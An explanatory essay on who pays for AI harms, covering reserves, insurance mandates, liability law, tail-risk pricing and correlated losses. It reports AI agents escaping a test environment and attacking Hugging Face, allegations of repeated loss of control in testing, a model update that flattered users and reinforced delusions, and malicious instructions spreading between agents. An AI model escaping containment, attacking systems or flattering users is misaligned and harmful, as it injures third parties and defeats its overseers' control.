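# Budgeting for contingent liabilities from AI harms: reserves, insurance mandates, industry funds and public backstops

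## What a contingent liability from AI harm is and who ends up holding it

A contingent liability is an obligation to pay that arises only if an uncertain future event happens. A bank that guarantees someone else's loan has one, and so does a company that is being sued. AI creates contingent liabilities because it can injure people and damage property, and nobody knows beforehand when or how badly. Budgeting for these harms means deciding in advance who will pay. A company can set money aside as a reserve. A legislature can require companies to carry insurance (an insurance mandate), require an industry to pay into a common fund, or promise that the state will pay losses above what insurers and the industry can cover (a public backstop). Governments have used arrangements like these for nuclear accidents, oil spills, terrorism and bank failures, but hardly any exist yet for AI.

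OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has a contingent liability. California sued the company in November 2026, and OpenAI will owe the state money only if it loses in court or settles.

Whether a liability is explicit or implicit matters a good deal to governments. An explicit liability rests on a law or a contract. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a scheme in which developers would pay the US government a fee for each very large training run, and the government would in return pay for disasters on their behalf. The scheme would create an explicit liability if Congress adopted it, which it has not done. An implicit liability is a cost that no law obliges a government to bear but that it would probably come under pressure to bear after a disaster. If an AI system shut down a large city's power grid, no statute would oblige Congress to cover all the losses of households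 and shops, but voters would very likely demand that it try.

### A $20 billion harm and its payers

In a hypothetical case, a company releases a general-purpose AI agent, and a user tells it to make money. The agent writes a computer worm, which neither the user nor the company intended, and the worm spreads to millions of machines and does $20 billion of damage. The case borrows from examples in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), an article on US law.

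Victims bear the loss first, because the damage happens to them, and some will never recover anything. A victim who sues must show that the developer's conduct caused the loss, but as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, someone who has lost a bank password to an AI-assisted thief may never learn that AI played a part. Courts also tend to refuse compensation for injuries they consider unforeseeable. Suppose $4 billion of the loss stays with victims for such reasons, and courts order the developer to pay the other $16 billion.

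The developer has $6 billion in assets and a liability policy with a limit of $1 billion. This assumes the policy covers AI harm, which insurers have begun to exclude. After the insurer pays $1 billion and the developer pays $6 billion, the developer is bankrupt and victims still hold $9 billion in court judgments that nobody will pay.

Other developers owe nothing if they had no part in building the agent. No AI law makes the industry share one member's losses the way the Price-Anderson Act does for operators of American nuclear plants. So $13 billion of the loss is uncompensated, and the state has no legal duty to pay any of it. If Congress voted $8 billion in relief, taxpayers would bear that amount, the developer $6 billion, the victims $5 billion and the insurer $1 billion.

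In insurance, a layer is a band of loss between two amounts that is assigned to one payer. Here the insurer had one layer, and the developer's own assets made up another. Nobody had assigned a layer to the taxpayer, who bore the remaining cost because the other two layers had run out. A richer developer would have paid the whole judgment, but a large enough judgment would still have reached the taxpayer.

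### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when its assets are too small to pay the damages it could cause. Victims of such a firm can go unpaid, but economists worry as much that it will spend too little on safety before an accident.

Let *H* be the size of the harm, *A* the firm's assets, *c* its spending on precautions and *p(c)* the probability of the harm, which falls as *c* rises. The best *c* for society minimizes *c + p(c) × H*. A firm that counts only its own losses minimizes *c + p(c) × min(H, A)*, because it cannot lose more than it has. Once *H* exceeds *A*, the firm's expected loss no longer depends on *H*.

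The same reasoning applies to the invented developer, leaving its insurance aside. A precaution that cut the yearly chance of the worm from 2% to 1% would lower society's expected loss (the average loss, with each possible loss weighted by its probability) by 1% of $20 billion, or $200 million a year. The developer's own expected loss would fall by only 1% of $6 billion, or $60 million. If the precaution costs $100 million, society should want it, but the developer has no financial reason to buy it. If the worm were ten times worse, the precaution would be worth $2 billion a year to society but still only $60 million to the developer.

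In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil considers an AI system that kills a million people. Damages on that scale would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, so the company would have no further financial reason to care whether the harm grew larger. Van der Merwe and his co-authors reach the same conclusion and add that judges sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they think "enormous" liability unfair, so damages can stop deterring a company even before its assets run out. This argument covers only the effect of damages and leaves out other things managers plainly care about, such as their reputations and the prospect of prison, but within that narrow scope it seems hard to refute.

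Weil's remedy is for courts to award punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) when an AI system does a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The damages would reflect the catastrophe that did not happen. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 of these near misses for every real catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If there are only 10, he thinks punitive damages would probably fail to deter the most extreme risks.

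Trout objects that using punitive damages in this way would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional guarantee of due process. Harms that reliably signal a larger risk may also be hard to find, and courts and juries would estimate the connection inconsistently. A developer might decide that it is safer to invest in good lawyers than in good engineering. Trout would rather have the government charge a risk-based fee before any harm occurs. He concedes that the government's ability to pay is limited too, since it could not pay for a disaster that ended the society it governs.

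### Why expected relief weakens the case for insurance

Trout's argument for a government role starts from the claim that nobody would believe a government that said it would never rescue a critical industry or compensate the victims of a major disaster. The government is, in his words, "always implicitly exposed".

People who expect help have less reason to buy insurance. A hospital might have a 1% yearly chance of losing $10 million to an AI-driven cyberattack. A policy that covers the whole loss at a fair price would cost $100,000 a year. If the hospital's managers expect the government to give uninsured hospitals 60% of their losses after a large attack, the policy adds only $4 million of protection, worth about $40,000 a year on average. Cautious managers might still pay the $100,000, but many would not. More hospitals would then be uninsured when an attack came, and the pressure for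 relief would be stronger.

Developers can reason in the same way. If much of the economy runs on one company's models, its investors and lenders may count on a rescue and ask fewer questions about its safety record. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else will bear part of the loss. Trout draws his evidence from precedents such as terrorism insurance and too-big-to-fail banks, and does not measure the effect for AI. Expecting a rescue plausibly increases risk-taking, but the size of the effect is unknown. A legislature could not use theory to work out how much cover AI users would buy on their own.

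### How liability law sets the amount

All of this assumed that the developer owed the $16 billion, but US law is unsettled on whether it does.

Under the ordinary standard, negligence, a developer pays if its failure to take reasonable care caused physical injury or property damage. Van der Merwe and his co-authors think this standard already exposes developers to considerable liability, although courts have decided hardly any cases about general-purpose AI. Weil, however, expects courts to ask only narrow questions about AI, as they do after a road accident, when they ask whether the driver was speeding or texting but not whether the driver needed such a large car. He thinks a developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were weak.

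Under strict liability, the developer pays for harm no matter how careful it was. Courts apply this rule to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. They could extend it to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), but they rarely add new activities.

Two texts from 2026 would assign this liability in opposite ways. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risk, released one of them in July, a model bill for state legislatures called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. It declares frontier AI development abnormally dangerous and would make a developer strictly liable if its model caused 100 or more deaths, substantial injury to 500 or more people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months. Every frontier developer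 that helped build the model, including the maker of a base model that another company later modified, would be liable for the full amount and could seek contributions from the others. Companies that only use the model would owe nothing, and a developer could not shift the cost to them by contract.

The bill excludes harms that fall even slightly short of its thresholds. A worm that did $900 million of damage without killing anyone or disrupting infrastructure would not be covered, and its victims would still have to prove negligence.

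A more serious gap is that the bill would not require developers to hold insurance or keep funds in reserve. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), warns of failures so large that no "victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb" them. The institute wants developers to have a strong incentive to make models safe before release, and strict liability strengthens that incentive, but only up to the value of the firm. It does not solve the judgment-proof problem for damages above that value, which the firm could not pay.

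Illinois Senate Bill 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would have shifted the cost of some AI harms away from developers. A developer that published a safety protocol, followed it, and published a transparency report when it released the model would have been liable for "critical harms" only if it caused them intentionally or recklessly. Critical harm meant death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. It had to come about through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through a model that acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

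For the invented worm, and on the same assumptions as before, the outcomes compare as follows.

| Who pays | Court finds negligence | Shield of the SB 3444 kind | Strict liability under the model bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $1 billion | nothing | $1 billion |
| Developer | $6 billion | nothing | $6 billion |
| Other developers | nothing | nothing | nothing, unless one of them helped to build the model |
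| Left for victims and the state | $13 billion | $20 billion | $13 billion or less |

Strict liability makes the developer much more likely to pay, but does little to increase how much the developer can pay unless a second company shares responsibility for the model. A liability shield turns the developer's contingent liability into a larger implicit liability of the state, without reducing the damage.

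SB 3444 did not become law. According to PPC Land (2026), OpenAI testified for the bill and its rival Anthropic opposed it, and even the bill's sponsor thought it "highly unlikely" that the final version would give developers sweeping relief. In May, OpenAI disavowed the shield in written testimony, reproduced in Miller's *It's just a bill* (2026), saying that some people had mistaken its silence on the provision for an endorsement. The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on 22 May without a vote (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

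Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). Large developers must publish safety frameworks and hire outside auditors. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $3 million per violation, but lawmakers specified that the act gives private citizens no new right to sue (CBS News, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*). A $3 million penalty is 0.015% of the hypothetical loss, and it would go to the state. The act leaves Illinois law on who compensates victims largely unchanged.

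In 2025, the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove fault. The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and holds manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

It can take a long time to establish how much money is owed for a harm, as a 2026 case shows. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July and has called it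 a "warning shot".

Hugging Face, the direct victim, did not sue OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power, as TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reported. That figure may bear little relation to what the attack cost. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a small legal nonprofit, filed the first of the two suits on 29 September, asking for an injunction. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, notes that a 2025 California law stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own.

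California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, and no court has ruled on the suit. He alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta argues in the complaint that governments, businesses and the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

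The state wants court orders changing OpenAI's conduct, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). With two named defendants, that comes to $5,000 per violation, so the total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. On the same facts, the penalties would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 losses of control, would be $3.5 million if it counted each of the roughly 700 agents that allegedly took part in the attack, and could in principle reach $5 billion if it counted a million customers whom OpenAI had misled about safety. The state has not asked for the punitive damages that Weil would attach to a warning shot, so the penalties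 do not depend on how much worse the attack could have been.

OpenAI, or anyone else facing a claim like this, has three tasks that are easy to confuse. The first is to estimate the cost, which depends on how likely the company is to lose and how much it would then owe. The second is to record that cost in the accounts, or in a note to them, once it meets the thresholds in accounting rules. The third is to provide the money, from cash, an insurance policy, an industry fund or the public treasury. Doing one does not accomplish the others. The developer of the worm could have estimated its $16 billion liability correctly and recorded all of it, and still have had only $7 billion, including insurance, to pay it.

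## Estimating the cost of harms that are rare and large

The invented worm always did $20 billion of damage, so a 2% yearly chance of an attack cost $400 million a year on average. Nobody can estimate a real liability that way, because the size of the loss isn't known beforehand. Insurers instead estimate how often harmful events happen (frequency) and how much each one costs (severity) separately, then combine the two.

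Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, a paper on estimating catastrophic harm from AI, start from the standard insurance formula for the total loss over a period *t*:

*X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)*

Here *N(t)* is the number of events in the period and each *Z* is the cost of one event. If the cost of an event does not depend on how many events there are, the expected loss is the expected number of events multiplied by the average cost of one. Most of the difficulty is in estimating that average cost.

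### A worked example

Suppose that AI catastrophes costing at least $1 billion happen once every fifty years on average, a frequency of 2% a year. For severity, the example uses a Pareto distribution, a common choice where a few enormous events account for much of the total damage. The chance that an event costs more than *x* billion dollars is

*P(Z > x) = x^(−α)*, for *x* of 1 or more.

The tail exponent, *α*, describes the part of the distribution that holds very large, unlikely losses. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail. With an exponent of 1.1, 7.9% of events cost more than $10 billion and 0.63% cost more than $100 billion. With an exponent of 1.5, the figures are 3.2% and 0.1%.

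The average event costs *α/(α − 1)* billion dollars, which is $11 billion for the heavier tail and $3 billion for the lighter one. Multiplying by 2% gives expected annual losses of $220 million and $60 million, respectively.

Dividing that cost among payers means working out the expected loss for each layer. A layer from *a* to *b* pays nothing on a loss smaller than *a*, and pays its full width, *b − a*, on any loss larger than *b*. Above $1 billion, its expected payment per event is the area under the probability curve between the two amounts:

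*(a^(1−α) − b^(1−α)) / (α − 1)*

For the layer from $1 billion to $10 billion and an exponent of 1.1, this comes to $2.06 billion per event, or $41 million a year. Every event uses up the first $1 billion, so that layer costs 2% of $1 billion, or $20 million a year, whatever the exponent.

| Layer of loss | Expected cost a year, exponent 1.1 | Expected cost a year, exponent 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below $1 billion | $20 million | $20 million |
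| $1 billion to $10 billion | $41 million | $27 million |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | $33 million | $9 million |
| Above $100 billion | $126 million | $4 million |
| Total | $220 million | $60 million |

The two cases would be hard to tell apart after only a few events, because the median event costs $1.9 billion under the heavier tail and $1.6 billion under the lighter one. But the heavier tail makes the total almost four times as large and the top layer more than thirty times as large.

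Who should carry the cost therefore also depends on the exponent. If it is 1.5, developers and insurers could together carry nearly all of the expected loss, and a state that promised to pay for everything above $100 billion would take on very little. If it is 1.1, more than half of the expected loss is in the top layer, and an insurance mandate would leave most of the loss uncovered. Doubling the frequency, by contrast, doubles every row of the table and leaves the shares unchanged.

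Nobody can measure the exponent precisely, because catastrophes are too rare. An estimate from *n* past losses has a standard error of roughly *α/√n*, so telling 1.1 from 1.5 with ordinary confidence (two standard errors) would take about 30 catastrophes. At one every fifty years, that is 1,500 years of data, and the technology would change in that time.

The Pareto distribution is also flawed, because it has no upper limit. With an exponent of 1.1, $74 million of the $220 million comes from damage beyond the first $20 trillion of a single event. One estimate of what COVID-19 cost the United States is roughly $20 trillion. Capping losses at that level would cut the heavy-tailed total to $146 million, while the light-tailed total would fall by less than 1%. The top layer would still cost about fourteen times as much under the heavier tail as under the lighter one.

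Choosing a different curve can matter even more. Carpenter and colleagues mention the exponential distribution as their simplest case before moving to a more general model. Under an exponential distribution with an average of $3 billion, the chance that an event exceeds $100 billion is about one in 300 trillion, compared with one in 1,000 under the Pareto distribution with the same average. Either curve might fit a few dozen ordinary losses tolerably well.

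### From expected loss to premium

An insurer has to charge more than the expected loss. OpenAI reportedly has at most $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the think tank CSIS. A policy with that limit would pay out in full for every event in the worked example, because each costs at least $1 billion. Its expected loss is 2% of $300 million, or $6 million a year.

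The insurer also needs capital on hand for the year when the event happens, and its investors want a return on that capital. If it sets aside $150 million and they want 6% more than they would earn on a safe investment, the charge for risk is $9 million. Because the 2% probability is a guess, an insurer that fears the true figure is 3% would add $3 million for ambiguity. Together with the expected loss of $6 million, these charges come to $18 million. If expenses and profit take a fifth of the premium, the premium is $22.5 million, or 7.5% of the limit.

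These charges are invented, but the result is in line with what insurers told Trout (2025), who had earlier proposed the government fee. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports likely prices for catastrophic AI cover of about 6% to 10% of the policy limit, for limits up to a few hundred million dollars. By comparison, cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit, and professional liability cover for technology companies 0.3% to 3%. Trout expects that insurers would probably not offer catastrophic AI cover much beyond $500 million. His 6% to 10% range is a rough guide because it comes from conversations, not from policies that anyone has sold.

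Expected loss makes up only about a quarter of the premium in the example. A government that used private premiums to estimate the cost of AI harms would overestimate it almost fourfold, at least for this layer.

### Incidents per unit of use

Road safety officials can calculate deaths per mile driven. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) tried to construct a similar rate for frontier AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer that employs lead author Trout, carried out the analysis. The company has a commercial interest in persuading people that AI is becoming safe enough to insure, so the method deserves a close look.

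The company compared two indices covering 2023 to 2025. The incident index averages four series, each measured against its own starting level:

- reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from news coverage
- lawsuits involving generative or frontier AI
- OpenAI's disclosures about content moderation and reports of child exploitation material
- Anthropic's disclosures about banned accounts and the same kind of reports

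The usage index combines the number of people using ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, the number of ChatGPT messages, the volume of text models process, and business spending on access to models. The company counted business spending twice because the other series mostly reflect consumers.

By 2025, incidents had risen to 3.8 times their 2023 level and usage to 19.3 times, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%. With any one data series left out, the 2025 rate was between 11% and 31% of the 2023 rate. With any two left out, the rate fell in 35 of 36 combinations, and the exception relied on company disclosures with little data for 2023.

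These checks show that no single series drives the result, but not that the series measure harm. A lawsuit is an allegation, a banned account may be a prevented harm, and news coverage depends on what interests journalists at the time. OpenAI and Anthropic find more violations when they spend more looking for them. Businesses have strong incentives not to disclose their own failures. There are also only three yearly data points, some of them incomplete. Trout and colleagues acknowledge all of this and claim only that usage is growing much faster than incidents.

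One of Trout and colleagues' comparisons probably deserves more weight than they give it, because it is the only one that compares a company's incidents with its own usage. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold. The ratio of actions and reports to messages therefore fell by about an eighth, far less than 80%, although this comparison covers one year instead of two. Trout and colleagues suspect that better detection is hiding a larger improvement, and they may be right, but these data are not enough to tell.

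The headline result is less reassuring for a liability budget than it appears, because whoever pays for AI harms pays for incidents, and the incident index almost quadrupled. The index also gives a wrong answer about a refund the same weight as a death, so it can't be used to estimate the tail exponent.

Trout and colleagues are more worried about severity. The notable case in 2022 was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. In 2025 and 2026, families were suing AI companies for wrongful death. CSIS cites AI losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars in the Air Canada case to the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement, and concludes that any premium is a guess.

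That range exaggerates the problem somewhat. CSIS attributes all its examples to systems that confidently generate false content, which describes the chatbot well but not a copyright dispute. In another example, the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to fraud by criminals who used a deepfake of its executives. A third is a $110 million claim against Google that no court has upheld in CSIS's account. An insurer would sort these into separate lines of business, each with a narrower range, but few lines would have enough cases to fit a curve.

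### Scenarios and expert judgment

Carpenter and colleagues call the habit of inferring future risks only from past ones the Lucretius problem, and argue that AI makes it unusually bad. When regulators assess a new drug, they already know what liver damage looks like and mainly need to find out how often the drug causes it. With frontier AI, nobody can list everything that might go wrong, so nobody can construct a probability distribution over the possible harms.

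Terrorism insurance offers a partial precedent. In 2024, the US terrorism insurance program asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday and spread radioactive cesium downwind. The request specified the amount of explosive, the wind speed and the neighborhoods in the path of the dust. No such attack had happened, but an insurer could look up which buildings and workers it covered in the area and add up the cost.

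Carpenter and colleagues propose a regular exercise to estimate the cost of AI disasters. One group would write detailed scenarios, underwriters working independently of that group would assign each a probability and a cost, and decision-makers would combine the results. Repeating the exercise would gradually identify events that no one had imagined before. They expect the detail to restrain both pessimism and complacency, because underwriters can question how likely each step is when a scenario spells out every step.

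The method estimates severity better than frequency. Insurers in the Atlanta exercise were told to assume the bomb had gone off and to estimate only the damage. Budgeting for an AI disaster also requires an estimate of how likely it is. With no record to consult, that estimate has to come from expert elicitation, the structured collection of experts' probability judgments. Adding up the scenarios also leaves out any that nobody thought of, as Carpenter and colleagues accept.

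Experts have occasionally estimated well how likely a rare, large harm is. Trout and colleagues recount that early nuclear insurers put the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 for each year a reactor ran, while a government report from the same period put it at 1 in 20,000. A later study found that the insurers' figure was the right order of magnitude. However, reactors resemble one another and engineers can inspect them, which makes their risks easier to estimate. The insurers' success at estimating how often serious incidents happen also does not show that they could have estimated how bad the worst one would be.

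The dollar estimates for AI catastrophes from 2025 and 2026 are thinly supported. Trout and colleagues warn that a disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the United States several trillion dollars of economic output over five years. They base this on University of Cambridge scenarios from 2014 and 2015 about cyberattacks rather than on a model of an AI disaster. Their AI disaster would also cost at least twenty times its direct damage, which is a strikingly high ratio. By their own figures, the attacks of September 11, 2001 destroyed about $56 billion in lives and property (in 2026 dollars) and cost about $150 billion altogether, less than three times as much. They think insurers might withdraw cover, businesses might stop using AI and investors might flee. All of this could happen, but the size of the loss would depend on how frightened people were.

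The developer would not be liable for most of that lost output, because negligence law mainly covers physical injury and property damage. The state would collect less tax and face demands for relief. Forecasts of an AI disaster's economic cost and of the resulting legal claims can differ by a factor of ten or more, so people quoting such figures should specify which one they mean.

Trout and colleagues also propose a boundary of about $50 billion, which helps in dividing the cost. They expect private insurers to provide limited cover for catastrophes below it and virtually none for those above. They place September 11 and COVID-19 above the boundary, but not the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty software update crashed computers around the world. In the worked example, 61% of the expected loss lies above $50 billion if the exponent is 1.1, and 9% if it is 1.5.

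### Pricing from model evaluations

Loss data about AI goes stale quickly. Trout and colleagues note that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months. At that pace it grows eightfold during a one-year policy, and last year's claims come from systems that customers have since replaced. They therefore suggest testing the system itself and using the scores in place of some of the missing history. Their formula is:

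*premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)*

The first three terms make up the expected loss. The next two adjust for the system's safeguards and the industry where it is used. The accumulation term adds a charge for the risk that many customers suffer losses at once.

A bank might run a customer-service agent that handles 10 million conversations a year. In realistic tests, the agent makes one costly mistake in every 100,000 conversations, and claims over similar mistakes by human staff suggest a cost of $2,000 each. The expected annual loss is 100 mistakes at $2,000, or $200,000. An underwriter multiplies this by 0.8 because the safeguards are good, by 1.5 because financial mistakes can bring in regulators, and by 1.2 for accumulation, the risk that many losses happen together. With a 10% profit margin, the premium is $320,000.

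Basing premiums on inspections seems a sensible way to price small, frequent harms. It can distinguish between two systems that use the same model but have different safeguards, which industry-wide averages cannot do. Insurers already do this in other fields. According to Trout and colleagues, nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for good security.

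Testing works much less well for rare harms. An evaluator who runs *n* tests and sees no failures can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about *3/n*. This bank has about 10 million conversations a year, so showing that disastrous mistakes happen less than once a year on average would take about 30 million tests with no failures, all resembling real use.

Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, can put a lower bound on worst-case severity, but not the upper bound that Trout and colleagues suggest. If a red team extracts customers' account numbers, the worst case is at least that bad, but if it fails, another team might still succeed with other methods or more time. A failed attempt is useful evidence, and an insurer should charge less for a system that resists attack, but it does not rule out rare, very large losses.

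### Many losses from one fault

So far, the bank's losses have come one at a time. An insurer that covers many businesses depends on their losses being largely independent, so that when one has a bad year, most of the others do not.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing $10 million because of its AI agent. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If the failures are independent, the total will exceed $200 million in fewer than one year in 500, so an insurer with $200 million available is fairly safe. If instead all 1,000 companies use the same model, and there is a 1% chance per year of a single fault that hits all of them, the expected loss is still $100 million a year, but it comes from a $10 billion loss in one year out of 100, on average, and no losses in the others. Adding customers makes the insurer safer when failures are independent,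 but more exposed when they share a cause.

The real market lies between the two, and closer to the second than insurers would like. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted by CSIS, says insurers cannot afford a mistake by an AI provider that turns into "1,000 or 10,000 losses". Such a mistake might begin with a change like OpenAI's 2025 update, which made a widely used model more agreeable. OpenAI found that the model was reinforcing some users' delusions and reversed the update a week later.

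Losses can also arrive together for reasons that have nothing to do with a particular model:

- Three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing services that AI agents run on, so an outage at one could stop many agents at once.
- A malicious instruction could spread from agent to agent, although researchers have so far only demonstrated this.
- Agents from different companies could set off a spiral in one another's behavior, as trading programs have done in stock markets.
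- A single appeals court ruling could make every developer liable for something that was previously nobody's fault. Unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring parts of the American liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s.

The danger is smaller because, as Trout and colleagues point out, each provider runs several families of models with different weaknesses, developers patch faults quickly, and most application developers keep a second provider in reserve. A reserve provider protects well against an outage, but less well against a model that keeps running and gives plausible wrong answers, because nobody knows to switch.

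Insurers currently protect themselves by excluding large failures at model providers and keeping policy limits in the tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues consider the danger low or manageable for now under these terms, but expect that to change quickly. An exclusion leaves the loss with the customer, the victims or the state without reducing the damage.

Such correlation is a good reason to suspect a heavy tail, since it turns a thousand medium-sized losses into one huge one. Some of its causes, unlike the exponent, can be counted. Someone could measure what share of deployed agents depends on each model provider, cloud company and common software tool. Trout and colleagues believe nobody tracks this systematically. Counting would not produce an exponent, but it would be far quicker than waiting for 30 catastrophes.

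### The nine tests of insurability

Insurers have a standard checklist for deciding whether private companies can cover a risk. Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published its nine criteria in 1982. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, applied them to generative AI in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (October 2025).

| Criterion | What an insurer wants | The difficulty with generative AI |
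|---|---|---|
| Randomness of losses | Losses that happen by chance | Without systematic testing, it is hard to know whether failures are random |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case it can survive | Bad code could disrupt services on a massive scale |
| Average loss | A moderate, predictable amount | Losses may be large, and there is little data |
| Frequency | Enough events to estimate a rate | Data are scarce now, but should improve in the medium term |
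| Information asymmetry | To know about as much as the customer | Insurers struggle to check systems and safeguards |
| Adequate premiums | A price that covers the risk and that customers can afford | Uncertainty raises the price, which hurts small businesses |
| Coverage limits | Limits that suit both sides | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Some systems produce harmful or biased content |
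| Legal permissibility | Clear law | Copyright, liability and AI rules keep changing |

CSIS counted three criteria that generative AI violated, five that it had some trouble with and one that it passed comfortably. The Geneva Association's summary lists the three worst as maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry. The association describes its ratings as subjective and meant for discussion, so the reasons for the ratings matter more than the count.

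Maximum possible loss is the easiest of the three criteria to satisfy for a single policy, because the insurer can cap claims in the contract, for example at $300 million. It becomes a serious obstacle when thousands of policies might pay out together, or when somebody wants cover for the whole loss.

In the worked example with an exponent of 1.1, the average event costs $11 billion, but about 93% of events cost less than that. Most short records would contain none of the very large losses that raise the average, so an insurer that set premiums from its own claims history would usually charge too little.

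Information asymmetry means that customers know more about their own risk than the insurer does. The riskiest customers are then the most eager to buy cover, which insurers call adverse selection. The Geneva Association surveyed 600 people who make insurance decisions for businesses in six countries and found signs of this, with more demand for cover among those whose companies had suffered severe AI failures. Insurers often know very little about their customers' risk. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London market in 2025 and noted that most answers rested on opinion because underwriters collect little data about how customers use AI.

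CSIS regards this as the most fundamental failure and argues that fixing it would make all the others easier to fix. That seems right for ordinary business uses, where audits and usage records would help an insurer tell a careful bank from a careless one. They would help much less with the tail of rare, large losses, where the main problem is ignorance that everyone shares. OpenAI surely knows more than its insurers about how its models behave, but it does not know the tail exponent either.

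### A price that somebody will stand behind

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) argues that precision is the wrong standard to demand, because insurers can cover a catastrophe without knowing its probability. They need "only a price they are prepared to stand behind", set cautiously where evidence is thin. Insurers covered satellites before there was a record of satellite losses, and in 1957 they formed pools to cover nuclear reactors that had never melted down. For AI, they could start from the computing power used in training, the results of safety evaluations and how widely the developer deploys the model. Insurers lose money on claims if they charge too little and lose customers if they charge too much.

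Weil would have insurers charge extra for ambiguity, which he thinks would give developers whose systems are hard to evaluate a financial reason to be more open. In the earlier example, a developer that convinced its insurer that the yearly risk was 2%, and could not be 3%, would save the $3 million ambiguity charge plus the insurer's markup on it for expenses and profit.

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, are more doubtful. According to Trout's 2025 article, the record of cyber insurance leads them to expect that insurers will have great difficulty pricing one frontier developer's risk differently from another's. Trout agrees that this will be hard, but replies that even crude measures, such as the scale of a company's operations and the sectors it serves, would make developers pay more as they did more risky business. He adds that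 insurers could refuse to cover companies that skipped basic precautions. This is a reasonable defense of charging for the amount of activity, but it is weaker than Weil's claim, because a careful developer and a careless one of the same size might pay much the same under crude pricing.

Weil concedes that extreme, very unlikely catastrophes will probably have little effect on premiums, because an insurer that would go bankrupt in such an event has no more at stake than a paid auditor. Like the developer, that insurer would be judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay the full damages.

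The premium for the $300 million policy is $22.5 million whether the tail exponent is 1.1 or 1.5, because the policy pays its full limit in every event under both. A developer could make a $1 billion accident several times more likely to grow into a $100 billion one, and an insurer that priced its own policy perfectly would have no reason to charge more. Insurers can set a price, as Weil argues, but it will not cover the tail, as the skeptics argue.

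Weil responds that the same precautions tend to reduce both kinds of loss. Better containment during testing might have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and would also help in far worse cases. He would also add public oversight and require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and accept liability for false ones. The overlap is plausible for containment and security, but less obvious for a danger such as help with biological weapons, where a developer could have no small claims before a disaster.

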